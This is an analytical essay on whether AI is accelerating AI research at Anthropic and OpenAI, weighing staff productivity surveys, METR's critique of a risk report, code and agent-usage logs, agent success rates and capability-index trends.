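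Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later explained that staff had estimated their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless of AI. This excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but it can still include extra plots and dashboards within an ordinary project. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. An extended staff survey also suggests that the same model was far from doing the whole job. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect it to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher, and they were almost evenly split on whether it could handle ambiguous week-long tasks.

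The highest figure, from October 2026, is a roughly twelvefold speedup. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes this as the average answer in informal Slack polls, where Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. METR, which was then assessing the company, treated the polls as very loose evidence. Emoji votes on Slack are normally visible to everyone in the channel, so staff may also have been influenced by their colleagues' votes.

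| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Four researchers at leading AI companies and one former researcher | Software progress multiplier | About 1.2 |
| November 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff, mostly heavy users | Their own productivity with Opus 4.5 | 2 (median) |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff from a broader range of roles | Their own productivity with Opus 4.6 | 2 (median) |
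| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers surveyed by METR | Value uplift | 1.4–2 (medians) |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 workers | Speed at their tasks | 3 (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview, on projects they would have had anyway | 4 (median) |
| October 2026 | Anthropic staff in Slack polls | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | 12 (mean) |

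The 1.2 and 12 in the last column, estimated two years apart, are not directly comparable. The researchers in the top row were estimating how fast algorithms improved, which depends on chips as well as people. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a software progress multiplier of 1.2 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 1.4. If speed exceeds value at Anthropic by as much as it did in METR's survey, a speedup of 12 corresponds to a value uplift of 6 to 8. The rise is then four- to sixfold instead of tenfold. That would still be very fast growth, but the comparison assumes that the two groups made similar errors.

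The median's rise from 2 to 4 between February and March 2026 is even harder to interpret, because the later respondents all worked on research teams, had a much better model, and answered a differently worded question. Any of these differences could have raised the median.

Cotra notes that the figure of 12 is surprisingly close to her own rough estimate that researcher uplift at Anthropic must be around 10. This agreement deserves little weight, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and concerns how valuable AI is to researchers, while the staff were describing how fast they worked. If 12 means 6 to 8 in value, it still falls within the range of 4 to 9 that she calculated before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. But a poll average of 5 would also have fallen within that range, without adjustment, and an average of 20 could have been explained as speed exceeding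 value.

### METR's criticism of the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic also used the 16-person survey as safety evidence. Its February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Since the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, the report relied mainly on staff's judgments of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

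In its May review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought replacement had a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought it had no chance.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises how Anthropic presented the survey questions. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might have led people to understate what the model could do.

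Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three said the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify their views. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. It pointed out that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

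METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing anyone. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become much faster even if every respondent truthfully answered no to a question about full replacement. This is METR's most important criticism for a test between timeline views, because such a question can miss most of the speedup that short-timeline forecasters expect to see first.

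Anthropic responded by planning corrections. METR wrote a second version of its review, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR dropped two of its complaints, kept the rest, and recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and letting staff answer with any percentage. By November, the debate was no longer about replacing researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

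Enthusiasm for a new tool may therefore have raised the staff's productivity estimates, while the wording and purpose of the replacement question may have lowered their answers to it.

### Has practice made people better judges?

When Anthropic's Opus 4.5 figures came out, some readers dismissed them by citing METR's 2025 trial. Others replied that people had since learned much more about working with agents. METR's survey respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, but agents for only seven.

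A large speedup should also be easier to notice than a small one. The developers in the trial were judging whether a task of an hour or two had taken slightly more or less time than it otherwise would have. Someone is less likely to be wrong about whether AI sped them up when a job that used to take two days now takes a morning. According to Brinsa, one researcher at Anthropic told METR that some experiments used to go undone because they needed a day or two of coding first, and that staff with AI now test many more ideas. This is more convincing than a multiplier because colleagues could confirm the change in behaviour.

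But practice with AI does not help people remember what working without it was like. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position knows well how long a task takes with an agent, but increasingly has to guess how long it would take by hand. The guess may also be too high, because before AI they would have planned the work differently or asked a colleague for help.

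AI company staff in particular may also give inflated answers, because they are judging their own employer's product, often in the first weeks after getting a better version of it. One sceptic noted that such staff have long described each new model as transformative. People who love a tool use it more, so surveying heavy users, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, selects for enthusiasm as well as skill. In METR's survey, heavier and more experienced users reported larger gains, which could mean that practice makes AI more useful, that enthusiasts exaggerate, or both.

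Staff have probably become better at judging whether AI helps but worse at estimating how much. People who reported fourfold or twelvefold gains seem unlikely to have mistaken a slowdown for a speedup, as participants in the trial did, but their figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three. METR's results support this, since the people who knew most about biased estimates gave the lowest figures, and the highest figures did not hold up when checked.

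### What a survey can add to the test

Some forecasters would change their timelines substantially based on how much AI speeds up researchers. Greenblatt wrote in spring 2026 that if he believed researcher uplift at Anthropic was 4x, his median forecast for an automated coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away. He had already seen the poll with a median of 4x, but he kept his own estimate at 1.55x.

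Both can be reasonable, as a likelihood ratio with invented numbers shows. Suppose a median answer of 4 had a 60% chance if the true uplift was 4, and a 30% chance if it was 1.5, because enthusiastic people who think in terms of speed often give such answers. The ratio is then only 2, so someone who started at ten to one against an uplift of 4 would end at five to one against, which raises its probability from about 9% to 17%. A more careful survey would increase the ratio by making a high answer less likely when the true uplift is low.

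METR recommends defining value precisely and asking managers or people who study productivity, instead of asking workers about themselves. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who follow AI forecasting and understand exactly what researcher uplift means, even if they are not typical of the company. METR also suggests asking respondents how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. This would give respondents a reason to answer carefully, and some of them would find out what working without AI is like.

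Asking the same people the same questions again would help most. If respondents always overstate their uplift by the same factor, a rise from 2 to 4 is still a doubling, and short-timeline forecasts differ from the others in how much growth they predict. METR wants to survey its respondents again. Their median forecast of their uplift in March 2027 is 2.5. A much higher answer that month would be some evidence that AI's help was growing faster than they had expected, though weaker evidence if they had by then forgotten how long their work takes without AI.

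Low answers would be more informative than high ones, because most of the known biases in productivity estimates push them up. If Anthropic's staff had voted for 1.2 in October 2026, when they could use the company's best unreleased model, it would have been very hard to believe that AI was about to transform their research. Their actual vote for 12 is much weaker evidence, because enthusiastic staff might have given a high figure even if the true uplift was only 3.

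## What AI companies' records of code, agents and experiments show

AI companies' systems also log code changes, the hours agents run and the experiments researchers start, so these records don't rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this data in 2026.

Few of the logs measure research progress itself. Most record *inputs* (chips and agents' running time) or *activity* (writing code and running experiments). A *result* is something the company has learned or improved, such as a training method that needs less computing power. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with the coding agent, leaves five agents running overnight and finds forty new plots in the morning. The agents' hours are an input and the plots are activity, but there is a result only if a plot changes what her company does next.

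### Agents' working hours

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the organisation's agents had run for less total time than its staff worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. In *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, eWeek converts the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday to 24.8 agent-hours and explains that it includes the running time of subagents, the helpers that agents launch themselves. Ten subagents that each spend an hour on the same dead end add ten hours to the total. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents do three times as much research as people.

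OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), by October agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. This was an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half a workday. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

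Spending grew even faster between the two posts. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

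OpenAI could sell that computing power or train models with it, so its managers presumably think the agents are worth a lot. But the company's costs are probably below its list prices, and researchers who don't pay the bill may give agents jobs that are worth less than they cost. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

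### Code

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before its coding agent launched in February 2025. This share counts only lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The figure of 90% or more given by Anthropic's leaders also includes scripts and experimental code.

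The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. If Claude wrote all the code but engineers finished no more work than before, the share would be 100% with no speedup. In October 2025, Redwood Research published a guess that engineers might become less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, that AI generates half of new code at Google. This is the closest figure for Google DeepMind, but it has the same weakness and covers all of Google, not just the AI lab.

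Code per person is a better measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it started to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer. That timing makes AI the likely cause. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, so its engineers had less reason to pad their code than they would with an output target.

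Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa inferred a researcher uplift of about 2.5 from the same figure.

If people wrote a fifth of Anthropic's merged lines and the total was eight times the old level, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. This is hard to believe of a company where some staff have stopped writing code altogether. Anthropic's explanation of its method suggests that the human share is overstated, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines it does not trace to Claude include automatically generated files. If engineers now write half as much by hand as they did in 2024, the true human share is about 6%.

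The amount of code is also growing fast outside AI companies. Programmers made about a billion commits on GitHub in 2025, according to Anthropic, and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Part of the increase may come from new users, but it seems very unlikely that the world is producing 14 times as much useful software, so Anthropic's eightfold rise is less striking by comparison.

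The quality of the code is harder to establish. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone there agrees. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change. Anthropic ran it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Human review has still become a bottleneck, and Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern on GitHub.

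One of Anthropic's examples is an extreme "Cadillac task", meaning one done only because AI had made it quick. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were surely worth much less than four years of a person's work, but the drop in errors is a result and not just activity.

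### Experiments

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each as 2026 went on. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power also grew "significantly", and OpenAI's September post gives no figure for that growth. If computing power and experiments per experimenter both doubled, agents may have contributed very little. They may also have been essential, if researchers could not have kept twice as many chips busy by hand.

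OpenAI's records from that summer suggest that chips were in short supply. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models' share of the chips fell by 59%. Other models' use rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for most of the freed chips, as one would expect if computing power were holding them back, though the replacement work may have been less valuable.

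This also makes August's record harder to interpret. If the replacement experiments were smaller, the same chips could run more of them, which would raise the count without speeding up research.

In the November follow-up, OpenAI classes lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside its own index of model capabilities. An experiment that fails because of a bug counts as much as one that changes the design of the next model, so the count is better treated as a measure of activity. If experiments per researcher stopped rising while agent use kept growing, chips might have become the limit, or researchers might have learned to get the same answer from fewer experiments. These explanations have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion. Figures for how much computing power each experiment used, and how often experiments changed a model, would help distinguish them.

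### How often agents finish the job

Both companies use AI to judge from their logs whether agents succeeded. At Anthropic, a session counts as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause, and finished in about two hours what would normally take two to three days.

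OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need for them. The Rundown AI gives the share that agents finished with nobody stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A more generous measure in the September post counts a task as a success even if a person helped. More than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the preceding six months needed at least one intervention.

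Better models are only one possible reason for the rise. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. They could also have handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, in which case the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI's September figures also exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. Those tasks were probably messier than average, and agents may do worse on them.

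Doubling an agent's success rate does not double its user's speed. Suppose Ruth gives an agent a task that would take her three hours. She spends half an hour describing it and checking the outcome, and if the agent fails, she starts again by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes her 2.8 hours on average, a speedup of 1.07, and at 46% it takes 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4. In practice she would do better, because she could correct the agent halfway, reuse part of a failed attempt, or work on something else while it ran. But the example shows why agents could be in constant use at OpenAI in the spring without making research much faster, and why the gain could then have grown quickly.

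Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models. If agents don't get better at the second kind of work, it will take up a growing share of people's time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August. Deciding which project to fund takes few words, so this measure would miss some of AI's influence on decisions. But researchers' comments also suggest that agents played a small part in directing research. In interviews for the November post, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about. For its successor,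 GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

A drop in researchers' requests for technical help at OpenAI is one sign that agents save time. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers seem to have changed their habits because the agents' answers were good enough. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a speedup multiplier.

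OpenAI also announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system can receive. A month later, agents were finishing only about a third of 4-to-8-hour tasks unaided, so they presumably either need human steering to complete most longer tasks or fail at them. OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had been met. Its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be much more informative if the company says in advance what would count as missing it.

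Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the whole research process AI carries out, how the company oversees agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

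The growth since February is more impressive than the current level. If Claude had taken over 26% of the old work completely and given no help with the rest, the speedup would be 1.35 by Amdahl's law. Time spent supervising Claude would lower this figure, and any help Claude gives with the other 74% would raise it.

### Tests closer to research

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

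Anthropic warns that these are not real training speedups, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Its engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code for its main models, so no one could make that code another 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is still fair, since the task stayed the same. The comparison shows very fast improvement at work with a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check in minutes.

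Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. With so few cases, chance could have moved the second figure by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

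As Anthropic says, the test favours AI because it uses only moments when the person's choice could have been better. On 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the win rates for both kinds of moments hold in general, AI would beat people overall only if people chose badly in more than two thirds of their decisions. If they chose badly in one in ten, AI would win about 24% of the time. Such an assistant can still be useful, because a researcher can ignore its suggestions, but it is far from ready to choose the direction of research.

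In a more ambitious trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Without good supervision, the strong model performs no better than its weak supervisor, well below the level it reaches when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed all their own experiments, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

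The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents did about four times as well with ten times the hours. Later gains are usually harder to make than early ones. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a company needs methods that work on its largest models.

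An OpenAI survey of 101 people comes closer to measuring researcher uplift than most of these figures do. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This implies that a team of six with agents would be about as useful as a team of ten without them, a parallel uplift of 1.67. Researcher uplift, which is serial, would be lower. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, software progress would be at most about 1.3 times as fast.

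This is surprisingly low next to the twelvefold speedup in Anthropic's Slack polls. Respondents may have been reluctant to lose colleagues even hypothetically, and three months is too short to reorganise a team around agents. If they imagined using older agents instead of none, their answers would measure only part of the benefit. But teams would presumably let their least productive members go first, so losing 40% of the people would reduce output by less than 40%, which would make the uplift smaller. An advantage of the question is that people compare agents with something they know well.

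### Which figures would tell more

The published measures are very uneven in how much they tell about research speed.

| Measure | Company | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time per researcher | OpenAI | 11 times as much by October 2026 | Input |
| Median daily spending on agents | OpenAI | $600 in August to $2,400 in October 2026 | Input |
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Activity |
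| Experiments per experimenter | OpenAI | Record high in August 2026 | Activity |
| Share of research and development led by AI | Anthropic | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Activity |
| 2-to-4-hour tasks finished unaided | OpenAI | 23% to 46%, March to October 2026 | Results of single tasks |
| Speedup of a small training program | Anthropic | 3 to 52 times, May 2025 to April 2026 | Result on a test |

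The last two measures come closest to a company's real research results, which are better algorithms and models, but they cover only single tasks and one artificial problem.

In March 2026, before most of these figures came out, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The most direct one for research speed is compute efficiency, which measures software progress. If AI were speeding up that progress, one would expect a large and lasting rise in the rate at which compute efficiency improves. Chan and colleagues think companies could calculate this metric with moderate effort or less, depending on whether they have to train and test extra models.

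Outsiders would also need to know how much computing power went to experiments and how many researchers there were, to separate AI's help from the effect of extra chips or staff. Both are among the proposed metrics. Headcount alone is hard to interpret, because a company whose researchers have become more productive might need fewer of them or want to hire more.

Another of the metrics, how researchers divide their time, would reduce the uncertainty in estimates based on code. Kwa's figure for researcher uplift at Anthropic, for example, depends heavily on how much of their time staff used to spend coding. Chan and colleagues propose using software to record this. OpenAI's November post has a section on the subject, but records from before coding agents would be the most useful, and a company that didn't keep them can't collect them now.

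The list also includes trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and both together on AI research tasks. These would supply the missing comparison with work done without AI, but skilled participants are expensive and, as METR found, increasingly unwilling to take part. Tracking how often AI-written code is defective would be easier and would help show how much of an eightfold rise in code is useful.

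Some of these numbers would help competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report those to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so they benefit when the agents appear to help their own researchers a lot. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay for business customers, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays while arguing that customers will spend more as they find more value in AI. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruitment and to leave out weak ones.

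Warnings about AI can create the same incentive. Fortune (2026) covered OpenAI's September figures together with a warning by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the dangers. Anthropic published its measurements while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for developers to slow down together. Fast progress makes such a call more persuasive. Both companies may be sincere, but they could still choose the most dramatic numbers.

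Companies also have reasons to make the speedup look small. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic argued that it was still a long way from its warning sign of doubled progress, and a high estimate of uplift would have weakened that argument. Chan and colleagues point out that evidence of AI outperforming people at research could alarm the public about unemployment or an intelligence explosion, though evidence that AI still needs people could undermine the marketing of agents. When OpenAI published its agents' success rates in November, it also stressed that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted by Udinmwen).

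These pressures probably affect which numbers the companies publish more than whether the numbers are accurate. Staff could reveal that a count of merged code was false, but nobody outside would notice if a company left out a disappointing measure. Figures that make agents look less capable therefore deserve extra weight, because the companies could have withheld them. Examples include Anthropic's test in which its models lost to researchers about 80% of the time, and OpenAI's figures on how often people stepped in to rescue its agents.

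## Whether AI models are improving faster, and how much of that is due to AI

Testing whether a company's models are improving faster requires scoring several generations of them on one scale and checking whether the trend has become steeper. Records of code and agents' working hours can't show this. METR ran such a test at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It then had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, because models can also improve faster when a company hires well, buys more chips or has a good idea.

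### How a capabilities index works

No single benchmark stays useful for long. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard one, and a few years later the best models answer nearly all of them. A capabilities index therefore combines many benchmarks using *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, *b*, plus a number, *a*, for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For an index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula for the probability of a correct answer:

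1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Models from 2024 and 2026 can have scores on the same scale even if they share few benchmarks, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they took. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released a little over a year later, scores 150.

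Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method. Anthropic combines its own results with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets overlap so little that AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

In the formula, adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. Suppose a year of progress used to multiply the odds on some hard question by nine, which takes a model from a 10% chance to 50%. If the index rises twice as steeply, a year multiplies the odds by 81, which takes the model from 10% to 90%. A doubled slope means models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two. It doesn't mean they are twice as useful or bring in twice as much revenue.

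Saying that AI models are improving "twice as fast" is only meaningful if the scale has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. If high jumpers were judged with bars of unknown height, we could see who jumps higher, but we couldn't tell whether one athlete had improved twice as much as another without knowing the gaps between the bars. Item response theory estimates the equivalent gaps in difficulty between test questions from the pattern of successes and failures, but it has to assume something about how difficulty is distributed.

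### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

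METR saw benchmark scores, unavailable to outsiders, for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa explains that METR did not ask to try those models itself and worked from records and interviews. A model may be helping Anthropic's researchers for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. METR placed the unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most employees got access.

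It estimated that since October 2025 AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong that refits METR's graph in several ways, gives the new trend as about 29 points a year, so the old trend must have been about 15.

The confidence interval understates how uncertain the estimate is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR analysed the data in other ways, including with different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection therefore matters in practice, because Anthropic's progress has either nearly tripled in speed or hardly changed, depending on how difficulty is distributed.

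The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so part of the later rise would only correct that error, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including the competitors' models would distort the comparison.

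Most of the METR team concluded from the index and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, kept the restriction and still considered the finding significant.

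### One big jump, or a faster pace?

A single unusually good model can make a trend look steeper when the underlying pace has not changed. The obvious candidate is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The 4.3 is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress because it mostly reflects the single jump to Mythos Preview.

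Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's pre-Mythos models, but this might simply be because Mythos models are larger than Opus models. The next Opus model, Opus 4.7, supported this explanation. Anthropic placed it only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

A step of 5.8 points could explain much of the measured acceleration, but a rough check counts against a step followed by a return to the old pace. If Anthropic's models had improved by 15 points a year both before and after Mythos Preview, apart from the step, a straight line fitted to the whole year from October 2025 would still be roughly one and a half times as steep as the old trend. But the estimated acceleration should then have fallen between April and October, as further improvement at the old pace diluted the step. Instead, it went from 1.86 to 1.9. The check is rough because Anthropic and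 METR did not use the same data or the same break.

Most of the evidence for continued acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The recent internal models do not fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to METR's 1.9.

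One public result also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation, because a cheaper model caught up sooner than size alone would predict. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI, slightly above the 161 of Fable, the public model in the Mythos class, at half the price. It was the first Opus on the Mythos trend line. But dprkay suspects that the newer Opus models improved partly because Anthropic could *distil* Mythos, or train smaller models on its output, which would help them catch up quickly but only speed up their progress temporarily. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend is 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, so the Opus models would soon overtake the larger family unless one of the trends changed.

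There can also be both a jump and a faster pace. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the old one. Waiting ten weeks after an early version of the model, to give researchers time to benefit from it, gave 1.69. These figures seem a better guide to the lasting change than 1.9 because they don't count the jump as part of the trend, but they come from very few models. Two of the unreleased models on the graph share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, in which case the graph contains less independent evidence than it seems to.

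### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

The ratio can also be high because the earlier rate was low. Anthropic's models are improving at 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast as an earlier rate of 15 points a year, but less than 1.5 times as fast as one of 20. METR noted that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the increase since then look larger than it is.

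Developers also changed how they train models during METR's baseline period, and began releasing reasoning models in the autumn of 2024. Anthropic released its first in February 2025, almost a year into the baseline. If Anthropic's models were already improving faster by the summer of 2025, the average for the whole period understates how fast they were improving when the later acceleration began.

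Epoch AI found a large acceleration across the industry around the time reasoning models appeared. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of capability, and tested how well each curve predicted results up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. On three of the measures, including the public ECI, two straight lines described the results best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models were better from the start, and their line was two to three times as steep.

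METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, changed in a similar way. The horizon was previously estimated to double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a 2026 update, puts the newer trend at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A steady rise in an index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, as dprkay notes, so halving the doubling time is much like doubling the index's slope.

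This earlier acceleration was as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, yet it began in 2024, when few people thought AI was doing much AI research. Jurkovic guessed that the tools of that period made algorithms improve at most 1.3 times as fast. Developers had found a better way to train models, and presumably would have found it without AI's help. A steeper index alone therefore doesn't prove that AI is speeding up research, because the same inference would have been wrong two years earlier.

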